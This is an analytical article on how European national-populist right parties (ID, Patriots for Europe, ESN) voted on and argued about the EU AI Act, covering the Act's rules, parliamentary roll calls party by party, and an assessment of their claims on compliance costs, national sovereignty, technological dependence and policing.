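# The European national-populist right's opposition to the EU AI Act

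## The AI Act and the populist-right groups in the European Parliament

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, banning a few uses, attaching strict conditions to others and leaving most AI largely alone. The European Parliament passed it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

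Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) sit in political groups that cross national borders. The main nationalist group from 2019 was Identity and Democracy (ID), which dissolved after the 2024 elections. Two groups replaced it that July: Patriots for Europe (PfE), which includes France's National Rally and Hungary's Fidesz, and the much smaller Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN), which Alternative for Germany (AfD) dominates. "National-populist right" covers the parties in all three groups. Some of their politicians have attacked the AI Act as over-regulation, but most ID members voted for it, so any description of their opposition needs to specify the party, the date and the text.

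### What the Act bans and what it requires

Article 5 of the Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, bans several uses of AI, including manipulating people into harmful decisions, "social scoring" of citizens by their behaviour, predicting crime from a person's profile alone, and building facial recognition databases by scraping images from the internet or security cameras. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only to search for missing persons and trafficking victims, to respond to an imminent threat to life or a terrorist threat, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Each use needs prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and stop at once if it is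 refused.

Most of the compliance work concerns high-risk systems, which the Act allows under strict requirements. An AI system can be high-risk because it is, or is part of, a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU product law. It can also be high-risk because it serves one of the sensitive purposes listed in an annex to the Act, including hiring, education, access to public benefits, policing and border control.

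The European Parliament's summary of the adopted text, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), lists tools that filter job applications and evaluate candidates as high-risk. This would cover software for ranking applicants sold by a company of ten people. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, which include programs that score applicants on their personal data.

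Before first selling the software, the company must identify risks, such as the software marking down women or older applicants, and reduce them as far as is technically feasible. It must test the software against metrics it set in advance. The training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the company must examine them for bias. It may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for that bias only if no other data will do, and under tight safeguards. The software must log events automatically, and someone at the customer's organisation must be able to override a ranking or stop the software.

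The company must also write technical documentation, run a quality management system, put the product through a conformity assessment (a check that it meets the Act's requirements), sign a declaration, affix the CE mark and register the system. It must keep the documents for ten years. Small firms may use a simplified documentation form, which the Commission has to supply, and the quality management system need only be proportionate to the organisation's size. These concessions mainly simplify the paperwork, since a small firm still has to meet the same requirements on data, testing and human oversight.

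The employer that buys the software has duties too. It must follow the instructions, put a trained person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. Before using a high-risk system on its own staff, it must inform them and their representatives.

Lighter rules apply to AI that might mislead people. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), explains that users must know when they are talking to a machine. Providers or users must also label deepfakes and other AI-generated content.

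The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. According to the European Parliament's press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, providers of these models must comply with EU copyright law and publish a detailed summary of the content they used for training. Providers of the most powerful models, which could pose "systemic risks", must also evaluate the models, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

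Article 99 caps fines at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and at €15 million or 3% for breaking the high-risk or transparency duties. The cap is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small ones. If the hiring-software company had a turnover of €2 million, it would therefore risk a fine of at most €60,000 for breaking its high-risk duties.

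National authorities and the European Commission share enforcement. Each member state appoints a market surveillance authority, and the hiring-software company would normally answer to the one in its own country. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models. This split is relevant to parties that object to handing powers to Brussels, because under the 2024 text most companies with high-risk systems would deal with a national regulator, though one applying EU rules.

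The Act did not apply all at once. Article 113, which Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) reproduces, set four dates:

- **2 February 2025:** the bans, and a duty to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it.
- **2 August 2025:** the rules for general-purpose models, the supervisory bodies and most of the penalties.
- **2 August 2026:** nearly everything else, including the duties for listed high-risk uses such as hiring.
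- **2 August 2027:** high-risk AI in products that need an outside safety check.

Politically, the most important date is 2 August 2026. Parliament's press release gave 36 months for high-risk obligations in general, but that period applied only to AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law, has since moved the two high-risk deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

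### How a law gets through Parliament

Only the Commission could propose the AI Act, and both Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had to approve the same text. In Parliament, a bill goes first to a committee. According to the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*, the committee appoints a rapporteur to draft Parliament's position and lead its negotiators, and the other political groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs to follow the bill. The AI Act had two lead committees, internal market and civil liberties, and a rapporteur from each.

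The committee's report usually becomes the mandate for talks with the Council. A tenth of all MEPs can force the full Parliament to vote on that mandate in plenary. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) counts 20 such challenges to the 187 committee mandates of the 2019–2024 term, and all 20 failed.

Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission then meet in "trilogues" until they reach a provisional agreement. The committee votes on the agreement as a whole, followed by the plenary. MEPs can still table amendments at that stage, but Del Monte notes that any change would send the text back to the Council for renegotiation. In practice, the final vote is close to a choice between accepting and rejecting the whole text. A vote in favour therefore shows that a member preferred the package to no deal, though the member may have disliked parts of it. A member who votes against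 may object to only one chapter.

European Sources Online records that the Council settled its position on the AI Act in December 2022 and that Parliament endorsed its own in plenary in June 2023. Negotiators reached agreement on 9 December 2023, Parliament approved the result on 13 March 2024, and the Council followed on 21 May. MEPs therefore took two important plenary votes on the Act, one on Parliament's opening position and another, nine months later, on the compromise.

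In a roll-call vote, Parliament records by name whether each member voted for, voted against or abstained. Abstentions do not count towards the result, because Article 231 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets Parliament act by a majority of the votes cast, and Parliament counted only votes for and against under Rule 187 of its rules of procedure (European Parliament, 2019). Rule 194 of the later rules has the same wording (European Parliament, 2025).

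A party that abstains withholds its approval without doing anything to stop the law, so counting abstentions as votes against overstates the opposition. If 300 members vote for a text, 250 vote against and 100 abstain, the text passes, even though fewer than half of the 650 who took part supported it. If the 100 had voted against, it would have failed by 350 to 300.

Parliament adopted the AI Act at first reading, so the ordinary rule applied. At second reading, by contrast, rejecting or amending the Council's text takes a majority of all members, currently 361 of 720, so abstaining on a motion to reject has the same effect as voting against it.

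### From Identity and Democracy to two successor groups

AfD still belonged to ID when MEPs took the final vote on the AI Act in March 2024. On 23 May 2024, ID's leadership expelled all nine AfD members because the group "no longer wishes to be associated with the incidents involving Maximilian Krah" (quoted in Agence Europe's *AfD excluded from ID group in European Parliament*).

Krah, AfD's lead candidate for the European elections, had told an Italian newspaper that not everyone who wore an SS uniform was a criminal, and German police had arrested one of his staff on suspicion of spying for China. Riegert (2024), in *Germany's AfD given boot from EU Parliament far-right group*, traces the quarrel to an earlier meeting at which AfD figures discussed mass deportations, after which Marine Le Pen of the National Rally asked for assurances that she did not get. None of this concerned technology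 policy, so the split is not evidence of a disagreement about AI.

Brussels Signal (2024) reported that five of ID's seven other parties voted to expel AfD: France's National Rally, Italy's Lega, Belgium's Vlaams Belang, the Danish People's Party and the Czech party Freedom and Direct Democracy. Austria's Freedom Party (FPÖ) and the Estonian Conservative People's Party wanted to keep AfD. ID had 59 members before the expulsion, according to the German research institute SWP.

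PfE formed on 8 July 2024 with 84 members from 13 parties and alliances, making it the third-largest group in Parliament. Dębiec (2024), in *Patriots for Europe*, calls it in effect a new incarnation of ID, and SWP describes the two as nearly identical. That is fair for the leading parties, but a count of the founding members by origin shows that it is a misleading guide to past votes. The seat numbers come from Agence Europe's *Chaired by Frenchman Jordan Bardella, new ‘Patriots for Europe’ group* and the origins from SWP.

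| Where the parties came from | Parties in PfE, with seats in July 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| ID | National Rally, France (30); Lega, Italy (8); FPÖ, Austria (6); Party for Freedom, Netherlands (6); Vlaams Belang, Belgium (3); Danish People's Party (1) | 54 |
| Another group, or none | Fidesz, Hungary (11, no group); ANO, Czechia (7, from the liberal group Renew Europe); Vox, Spain (6, from the European Conservatives and Reformists) | 24 |
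| Newly elected to Parliament | Oath and Motorists, Czechia (2); Chega, Portugal (2); Voice of Reason, Greece (1); Latvia First (1) | 6 |

More than a third of PfE's founding MEPs, 30 of 84, came from parties that had never belonged to ID. ANO's MEPs had sat with the liberals in the previous term, and Fidesz had belonged to no group since 2021. The AI Act votes of the parties now in PfE are therefore spread across different groups and the non-attached members, and four of these parties had no MEPs at the time.

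ESN followed on 10 July. *AfD and allies form new far-right group in Brussels* (Liboreiro and Genovese, 2024) lists its 25 members: 14 from AfD, three each from Poland's Confederation and Bulgaria's Revival, and one each from France's Reconquête, Slovakia's Republika, Hungary's Our Homeland Movement, Lithuania's People and Justice Union and the Czech Freedom and Direct Democracy. The Czech party joined AfD in ESN despite having voted in May to expel it from ID. The FPÖ, which had defended AfD, joined PfE. A group needs at least 23 members from at least seven countries, so ESN had two more members than it needed. Because AfD holds more than half of ESN's seats, the group's position on a bill will often be AfD's.

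At their launches, both groups spoke mainly about migration, the Green Deal (the EU's climate programme) and national sovereignty. Reporters did not list AI among the groups' priorities.

The mainstream groups have kept PfE and ESN out of senior posts, a practice known as the cordon sanitaire. In 2024 the two groups received no committee chairs, and SWP expected the majority to deny them rapporteurships as well. They can send shadow rapporteurs to negotiations, but other groups usually write the text, so PfE and ESN have little chance to shape a law and lose little by opposing it. The practice has since weakened. Voxeurop's *The European Parliament's far-right cordon sanitaire is quietly unravelling* describes it as officially intact but gradually weakening.

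### Why the European Conservatives and Reformists are a separate case

The European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) also sit to the right of the centre-right European People's Party, and parties move between them and the populist right. Vox left ECR for PfE, and the Finns Party had earlier left ID for ECR, as an Estonian member did in 2024. But ECR, founded in 2009 by British Conservatives, Poland's Law and Justice and the Czech Civic Democrats, came through the 2024 reshuffle intact. Italy's governing party, Giorgia Meloni's Brothers of Italy, is now its largest member, with 24 of 78 seats.

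The cordon sanitaire does not apply to ECR. In 2024 its members won two of Parliament's vice-presidencies and three committee chairs, and Riegert notes that the group sided with the majority on legislation more often than ID did. An ECR vote for a law can reflect the group's part in negotiating it, a role PfE and ESN rarely have. This makes ECR a useful comparison. When it votes the same way as the populist right, the reason may be a general right-wing dislike of regulation rather than anything particular to nationalist parties.

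## How the populist right voted when the Act was passed

ID mostly abstained when Parliament voted on AI in 2022, and mostly voted for the AI Act in 2024. The table shows the votes for, votes against and abstentions in four roll calls from those years. It includes ECR for comparison, and The Left, Parliament's most left-wing group, because that group cast the most votes against the Act.

| Vote | All members | ID | ECR | The Left |
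|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution on AI in a digital age, 2022 | 495–34–102 | 22–2–34 | 3–0–51 | 0–26–8 |
| Lead committees, 11 May 2023 | 83–7–12 | 4–0–5 | 3–1–1 | 0–4–2 |
| Parliament's opening position, 14 June 2023 | 499–28–93 | totals only | totals only | totals only |
| Final vote, 13 March 2024 | 523–46–49 | 41–1–11 | 38–8–13 | 4–21–4 |

### From the 2022 resolution to Parliament's opening position

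The 2022 vote was on a non-binding resolution stating Parliament's opinion. According to the page *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* on HowTheyVote.eu, which compiles voting data, Parliament warned in the resolution that the EU lagged behind China and the United States and urged it to set global standards for AI. More than half of the ID members who voted abstained, as did 51 of ECR's 54.

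The site's totals by group and by country narrow down who abstained. Only five French and four German MEPs did so, so at least 25 of ID's 34 abstentions came from other countries. Many must have been from Italy's Lega. AfD had nine MEPs, so it cannot have abstained as a bloc, though it did so two years later. All 19 Hungarian MEPs who voted, including those from Fidesz, were in favour. The resolution covered much more than the AI Act, so the vote is weak evidence of what any of these parties thought of the law.

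Parliament's two lead committees voted on the Act on 11 May 2023. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) shows that ID's members divided by party. All four who voted for the text came from National Rally. Three Lega members abstained, as did AfD's Nicolaus Fest and Anders Vistisen of the Danish People's Party. Nobody from ID voted against. Four of the seven votes against came from The Left, two from the European People's Party (EPP) and one from ECR.

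A month later the full Parliament adopted the text as its opening position, with 28 votes against. The European Parliament's summary and the press coverage give the totals without a split by group. But even if all 28 votes against came from ID, less than half of its roughly 60 members opposed the text.

Negotiations with the Council began on the evening of Parliament's June 2023 vote, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. A member could therefore vote for the text as a starting point and still reject the final deal.

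### Amendments on national powers, policing and borders

Amendments are more informative than votes on a whole bill because they show which passage a member wants to change. National Rally and AfD members began tabling amendments early. In the Legal Affairs Committee, which gave an opinion on the bill, members of both parties jointly signed Amendment 312, one of 218 in the European Parliament's *Amendments 310* (2022).

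National Rally's Jean-Paul Garraud signed many more amendments. Parltrack's *183 Amendments of Jean-Paul GARRAUD related to 2021/0106(COD)* includes one to the Act's opening recital, which explains the law's purpose. In the Commission's version, member states could not restrict AI systems unless the regulation expressly allowed it. Garraud wanted to give member states "a clear possibility of imposing restrictions" on systems that could pose a threat.

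This would have allowed more regulation by national governments. France could have restricted a hiring program that Germany allowed, and a company selling it in both countries would have had to satisfy two sets of rules. Recitals only guide interpretation, so the change would have needed matching articles to have much effect. Still, it is an objection to the EU's control over AI rules. A party can also object that the rules are too heavy, but that objection leads to different laws.

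The main dispute in plenary in June 2023 was over policing. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists 28 roll calls on amendments and separate parts of the text, ten of them on Article 5, which contains the bans. Parliament's draft prohibited live facial recognition in public places. The EPP proposed amendments to restore the Commission's proposed exceptions for police, which were much like those in the final Act. Agence Europe reports that MEPs rejected all of these amendments.

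In a statement to The European Conservative, AfD's Markus Buchheit attacked MEPs who supported live facial recognition, although a nationalist party that campaigns on crime might have been expected to side with the EPP on this issue. Buchheit spoke as one member, so his statement does not establish how AfD or ID voted on the amendments, but it does show that not everyone in the group wanted the Act to give the police more freedom.

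The same article in The European Conservative also said, too broadly, that MEPs had banned the use of AI for border security. Parliament's text banned emotion recognition in border management, along with its use by police, employers and schools. But the digital rights organisation Access Now complained, in the full title of its *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023), that the new bans on surveillance did not protect migrants. A party that wanted AI at the EU's borders had less reason to oppose this text than the article implied.

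### The final vote, party by party

On 13 March 2024 MEPs voted on the text of the Act agreed with the Council. Of ID's 59 members, 41 voted for it, one voted against, 11 abstained and six did not vote. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024) lists surnames by political group. The next table sorts the ID names by national party and adds members of other groups whose parties later helped to found PfE or ESN.

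| Later group | Party, with its group in March 2024 | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PfE | National Rally, France (ID) | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| PfE | Lega, Italy (ID) | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| PfE | Fidesz, Hungary (no group) | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| PfE | FPÖ, Austria (ID) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PfE | Vlaams Belang, Belgium (ID) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PfE | ANO, Czechia (Renew Europe) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| PfE | Danish People's Party (ID) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
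| PfE | Vox, Spain (ECR) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **PfE total** | | **49** | **0** | **6** |
| ESN | AfD, Germany (ID) | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| ESN | Freedom and Direct Democracy, Czechia (ID) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ESN | Republika, Slovakia (no group) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ESN | Reconquête, France (ECR) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **ESN total** | | **0** | **1** | **11** |
| Neither | Estonian Conservative People's Party (ID) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

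Ivan David of Freedom and Direct Democracy was the only ID member who voted against the Act. All nine AfD members abstained, as did Lega's Susanna Ceccardi and Marco Zanni, the group's chair. Outside AfD, 41 of ID's 44 voting members (93%) supported the Act.

Nobody from the parties that later founded PfE voted against the Act, and PfE's largest parties helped to pass it. Nobody from the parties that later founded ESN voted for it.

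Members of mainstream German parties to AfD's left also abstained. Of the nineteen German MEPs who abstained, five belonged to the liberal Free Democrats, who were then part of the federal government, and two to the Christian Social Union, the Bavarian conservatives. AfD's abstention is therefore poor evidence of a specifically populist position.

The comparison with ECR also weakens the idea that the populist right led the opposition. ECR had more influence over legislation than ID, yet it was less favourable to the Act. According to the group totals on HowTheyVote.eu, 64% of ECR's voting members supported the Act, compared with 77% of ID's. Polish and Italian members cast 30 of ECR's 38 votes in favour. Two Sweden Democrats, Johan Nissinen and Charlie Weimers, were among the eight ECR members who voted against.

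The Left cast 21 of the 46 votes against. ECR added eight, non-attached members seven and the Greens six. The remaining four came from Renew Europe, the EPP and ID.

The Act would have passed by 482 votes to 45 without ID's votes, and by 440 to 157 if every member of ID, ECR and The Left who took part had voted against it. Because ID's votes could not have changed the outcome, they are only a rough guide to how its members would have voted had the result depended on them.

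A roll call also doesn't show why members voted as they did. Weimers, a Sweden Democrat, and Manon Aubry, a French member of The Left, both voted against the Act, but they are unlikely to have had the same objection. Abstentions are even harder to interpret, since members may abstain because they dislike the law, because they approve of only part of it, or because their colleagues disagree.

Some members changed their positions, in both directions. The three Lega members who had abstained in committee in May 2023 all voted for the final text, as did Vistisen. Milan Uhrík of Republika and three German Free Democrats went from voting for to abstaining, and the Dutch ECR member Rob Rooken went from voting for to voting against.

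Between the two votes, negotiators had replaced Parliament's ban on live facial recognition with permission for police to use it under strict conditions. This could explain why a party that favors police powers came to support the Act and why some liberals became less supportive. But the negotiators changed much else in the same months, and each member had a single vote on the entire text, so the roll call does not confirm this explanation.

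A mistaken vote is a less likely explanation. Members can notify Parliament afterwards that they meant to vote differently, although the result stands. Only two did so for the AI Act, Dorien Rookmaker of ECR and Monika Hohlmeier of the EPP, and neither was from ID.

### The governments' vote in the Council

Some populist-right parties also had a say through their national governments. In May 2024 Fidesz governed Hungary, and Lega was a junior partner in Giorgia Meloni's coalition in Italy. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2024) records that ministers adopted the Act on 21 May.

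The Act could have passed even if Hungary, Italy or both had opposed it, because the Council needed only a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Adoption alone therefore does not show that either government voted in favour.

The governing parties' MEPs had strongly supported the Act two months earlier. All seven Fidesz members who voted were in favour, as were 16 of Lega's 18 and all eight from Meloni's Brothers of Italy. By voting against it, Fidesz and Lega would have opposed a text that their own governments had helped to negotiate. National Rally had no ministers in the Council and so did not face this conflict, but all 17 of its members who voted also supported the Act.

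## What populist-right politicians said against the Act, and how it stands up

On 12 March 2024, the day before the final vote, Jean-Lin Lacapelle of National Rally spoke for ID in the plenary debate. According to the European Parliament's record, he called the law necessary because AI affects every field and carries dangers. As an example, he said that a spokesperson for Emmanuel Macron's party had posted a doctored video of Marine Le Pen and claimed that she was speaking Russian.

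Lacapelle said ID had helped secure stronger human control over AI. He also claimed credit for letting police use AI to find kidnap victims, investigate possible Islamist attacks and fight child sexual abuse material. He welcomed the defeat of left-wing proposals to ban AI that forecasts illegal border crossings and to make AI systems promote diversity. He added that important gaps remained, but did not list them.

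ID claimed too much credit. It may have argued for human oversight of high-risk systems and for police exceptions, but the Commission's 2021 draft already required the oversight and contained exceptions much like those in the final Act.

A week later, Christine Anderson of AfD gave voters a more critical account in *AI* (Anderson, 2024). She said AfD abstained because it could neither simply reject the law nor agree with it. She called regulation "undoubtedly necessary" but warned that over-regulation could make Europe lose technological and economic ground. She objected that the text was imprecise and that other parties had blocked ID's amendments, but said rejecting it would have meant no regulation at all, even for high-risk technologies.

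That last reason explains the vote poorly. ID's votes could not have changed the outcome, so AfD could have voted against the text without risking leaving AI unregulated. The reason is better evidence that AfD wanted voters to see it as favouring some regulation but disliking this version.

The tone had been similar in June 2023, when Parliament debated its opening position. The European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023) shows that no speaker from ID, Fidesz or Slovakia's Republika asked members to reject the law. Anders Vistisen of the Danish People's Party, speaking for ID, said the group would look at the rules with a positive mind. Republika's Milan Uhrík, now in ESN, asked who would go to prison if a self-driving car killed someone, and wanted sensible regulation. Edina Tóth of Fidesz read out a rhyming, AI-written speech in favour of the Act. Her colleague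 András Gyürk wrote that Fidesz supported every effort to set safe limits for AI, which he expected to raise Hungarian productivity by as much as 26% by 2030.

### Costs, small firms and innovation

The most common complaint was that the Act would burden companies. In the June 2023 debate, Alessandro Panza of Lega said the Commission and Parliament were on the right track but warned them against "regulatory bulimia" that would impose more obligations on small firms. The following month, in the German Bundestag, AfD's Barbara Lenk said a Left Party motion on the EU's AI rules sought "unbounded regulation" that would stifle start-ups (Lenk 2023, *Barbara Lenk, July 6, 2023, Artificial Intelligence*). The motion demanded tougher rules, so her speech is better evidence of AfD's general attitude to regulation than of its view of the Act itself.

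None of these politicians gave a figure for the cost of compliance. The best-known estimates date from 2021 and concern the Commission's draft. The Commission's impact assessment put the cost at €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. For a hiring-software company with a turnover of €2 million, the total would be less than 1% of annual turnover.

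But the study behind the assessment, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, also estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The set-up alone would take 10% to 17% of the same company's turnover. Panza's worry about small firms therefore has some basis, though much depends on whether a company already has such a system. A maker of medical devices will, while a young software firm may not.

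In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally critical of technology regulation, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy far more, €31 billion over five years, and cut investment in AI by almost a fifth. CEPS replied that the full extra cost applied only to high-risk systems, and only to firms that had none of the required processes in place. All these figures predate the chapter on general-purpose models and the final concessions to small firms, so they are a rough guide to the law that Parliament passed.

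Besides simpler paperwork and lower fines, the Act gives small firms priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. In March 2026 the European Parliament backed extending the support for small firms to somewhat larger ones. A sandbox can help a company learn what the rules require, but the company still has to do the work of complying with them.

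After the Act had passed, Mathilde Androuët of National Rally made a broader case in a question to the Commission, *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Androuët, 2024). She cited Mazzini, who had led the drafting of the Commission's proposal. He had apparently said that "the regulatory bar may have been placed too high" and feared that legal uncertainty would paralyse European firms and benefit American ones. Mazzini's job makes him a good witness, and uncertainty is a more serious problem than the official cost figures suggest, because companies cannot budget for duties they do not understand.

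Androuët's other evidence is weaker. She noted that only 2% of AI patents awarded between 2010 and 2022 came from the EU and the UK, compared with 61% from China and 16% from the United States. These figures show that Europe was behind, but the Act cannot have caused this because the patents all predate it.

Claims that politicians and their guests made in 2025 have the same timing problem. The European Conservative's *Patriots Foundation Urges Pluralism and Deregulation Over EU Tech Control* (2025) reports on a conference that PfE's foundation held in Brussels on 30 September. Aurelio Mustacciuoli, an engineer and entrepreneur, said small firms now spent more on compliance than on innovation. He was speaking of EU digital rules in general, including data protection law, and the article gives no figures. The AI Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply, though companies may spend money preparing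 for a law, or drop a product because of it, before it applies. Philippe Defraigne, a regulatory expert, made the more precise point that the technical standards companies needed to comply did not yet exist.

A September 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, supports part of this case. Draghi counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and he criticised the burden of the AI Act. But he also blamed fragmented markets, expensive energy and scarce capital. Investors in the EU raised 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% in the United States. If a start-up cannot find €50 million to train a model, repealing the Act would not solve that problem.

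The *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, from ERT, a lobby of large European companies, and other business groups, cites Draghi's estimate that the EU needs €750 billion to €800 billion of extra investment a year. It also puts the cost of complying with regulation in general at around €500 billion, which is not an estimate of the AI Act's cost.

At the 2025 conference, Vistisen blamed high energy costs as well as regulation. He said these costs had become a critical barrier to AI and that the EU's green agenda had made them worse. Draghi also considered energy too expensive, with industrial electricity at two to three times American prices. But he put much of the blame on imported gas and on market rules that let gas set the price of power, and he saw clean energy as part of the remedy.

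### Power in Brussels and in the member states

In March 2024, AfD's Markus Buchheit said his party supported regulating AI in principle but opposed any EU rules and wanted each country to regulate it based on its own priorities, according to Brussels Signal's *'Digital enforcer' Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act*. He argued that the EU was too sluggish for such a fast-moving technology and that nation states were more flexible.

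Buchheit had a point about speed. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 without specific rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. Parliament had to add those rules while the bill was already in progress, and the Act took more than another year to finish. But it is unclear whether 27 national parliaments would have been quicker, and Buchheit gave no example of one that had been.

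Enforcement is less centralised than his complaint implies, since most companies with high-risk systems answer to a national regulator. The Act does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 5 lets police use live facial recognition only if their own country passes a law allowing it, and that law may set stricter limits than the Act. Member states may also keep or adopt rules that protect workers better than the Act does.

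The Commission still has considerable power. It supervises general-purpose models, can change the list of high-risk uses within limits, and settles disputes when one country's regulator objects to another's decision on a system. Most importantly, national parliaments generally cannot loosen or tighten the requirements for hiring software. So Buchheit was right that the power to make the rules had moved to the EU, although most of the enforcement stayed with member states.

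His remedy would also worsen the problem behind the first complaint, because separate national rules would multiply the work of compliance, and that would burden a small firm more than Google. In the June 2023 debate Andreas Schwab, a German Christian Democrat in the EPP, called for uniform rules to avoid a race among 27 member states. A nationalist may reasonably think self-government is worth the extra cost, but then the case for national rules rests on democracy, not on lower costs for business.

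Politicians outside the populist right also defend national powers. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot, a centrist, told the Assemblée nationale in 2025, apparently about the AI Act, that France had sought exemptions under subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot do the job well enough. France was bargaining for exceptions within a common law, however, while Buchheit opposed having one at all. The ECR Group warned in *Nudifier ban adopted but AI omnibus falls short on simplification* that the 2026 amending law risked concentrating more power in the Commission.

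### Dependence on the United States and China

National Rally mainly argued that Europe had fallen behind. Philippe Olivier told Parliament in June 2023 that his party supported the EU's wish to regulate but that rules were not enough. He said the EU had missed every technological turn of the past thirty years and that its countries had become a digital third world, exporting talent and raw materials and buying back finished products. Lacapelle similarly said in 2024 that Europe had to escape a digital "vice" between China and the United States.

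Five days after the June 2023 vote, the party's MEPs held a conference on AI in Paris. The proceedings, Patriots for Europe Foundation's *Relever le défi de l'intelligence artificielle en Europe* (2025), set out the reasoning in more detail. Androuët said that power in AI rests on data and computing capacity, and that the United States and China were fighting over both while Europe lagged. She did not want Europe to be a spectator before a Sino-American "steamroller". She also warned that governments' temptation to legislate could harm individual freedoms.

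This diagnosis could hold even if the Act were a good law. Training a large model takes chips, electricity, data and money, and Europe was short of most of these before 2024. Panza suggested that the EU had turned to regulation partly because it knew it lacked the resources to keep pace.

The Act could still deepen the dependence. Compliance has fixed costs, which a company with thousands of staff can absorb more easily than one with ten. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, said in March 2024 that Big Tech would handle the remaining bureaucracy more easily than small firms would. American companies must obey the Act when they sell in Europe, but they can build a business at home first, while a European start-up must comply in its home market.

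However, loosening the law would not necessarily help European firms most. The leading providers of general-purpose models are American, and lighter duties on those models would save them money too. Supporters of the Act think strict rules can be a European advantage. *Don't abandon our values*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the EU should fix problems of implementation without lowering its ambition, since the Act was meant to define a European path for trustworthy AI. Whether strict rules would give European firms an advantage is also uncertain, because buyers may prefer the better or cheaper product whatever its origin.

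The populist right has not agreed on how to treat the United States. Lacapelle wanted to be free of American dominance. At the 2025 conference, András László of Fidesz, president of PfE's foundation, called for closer cooperation with American partners on free speech. That doesn't rule out buying fewer American chips, but a group that relies on American allies in its quarrel with Brussels may find it harder to press for independence from American companies.

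If Draghi's estimate is even roughly right, no member state, except perhaps the largest, could fund a serious attempt to catch up alone. Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who steered the Act through Parliament, called for joint investment and shared supercomputers. Parties that want both European technological power and less power for the EU also have to explain who would pay for the computers and decide where they go.

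### Police, borders and political bias

Anderson feared that AI would give governments too much control. She asked what would stop police from searching the whole population instead of specific criminals, or banks from restricting the payments of people with unwelcome opinions. She wrote that AI could be the key technology for a Chinese-style social credit system and for predictive policing, which she called discriminatory.

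The Act's bans on social scoring and profile-based crime prediction directly address two of Anderson's fears. Her banking example is a stronger objection, because the high-risk list covers AI that assesses creditworthiness but leaves out systems that detect financial fraud, so the Act gives little help to a customer whose bank wrongly flags a payment. Anderson also worried about autonomous weapons. The Act does not cover them because defence is the member states' responsibility, and an EU law that did would intrude further on national powers than anything Buchheit complained about.

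Her colleagues in ID wanted the police to have more freedom to use AI. Panza urged Parliament not to fear using it against terrorism, arguing that Western democracies had the safeguards to use it well. Lacapelle counted exceptions for the police among ID's successes and was glad that AI could still help forecast illegal border crossings.

Live facial recognition makes it hard to reconcile the two positions by letting police look for particular suspects while forbidding mass surveillance. To find one suspect, the software has to measure every face that passes the camera and compare it with a list of wanted people. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who sat with the Greens, described the result in March 2024 as everyone being watched in the search for one person. Judges' approval and time limits reduce how often police use live facial recognition, but not how many people they scan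 when they do.

Anderson therefore had more in common with Breyer and The Left on this issue than with Lacapelle. Lacapelle was closer to the EPP, which lobbied for the police exceptions in June 2023, according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act', EPP lobbying*. AfD was not consistent either, since Lenk had dismissed algorithmic discrimination as a "phantom" eight months before Anderson condemned predictive policing as discriminatory.

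The complaint about political bias became more common over time. In June 2023 Vistisen said earlier EU regulation of technology companies had not protected free speech enough and had led the companies to censor users. At the 2025 conference Virginie Joron of National Rally accused the Commission of outsourcing censorship to the big platforms, and Tom Vandendriessche of Vlaams Belang said the EU had made them official censors. Hermann Tertsch of Vox said elites feared losing ground to sovereigntist parties.

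These charges mostly concern the Digital Services Act, a separate law on how platforms deal with illegal and harmful content, which Vandendriessche himself named. The AI Act does not prescribe which political opinions a chatbot expresses. It does require checks for bias in the data behind high-risk systems. Testing hiring software for unfairness to some applicants has little to do with censorship, though someone who thinks "bias" is a progressive codeword may still object to these checks.

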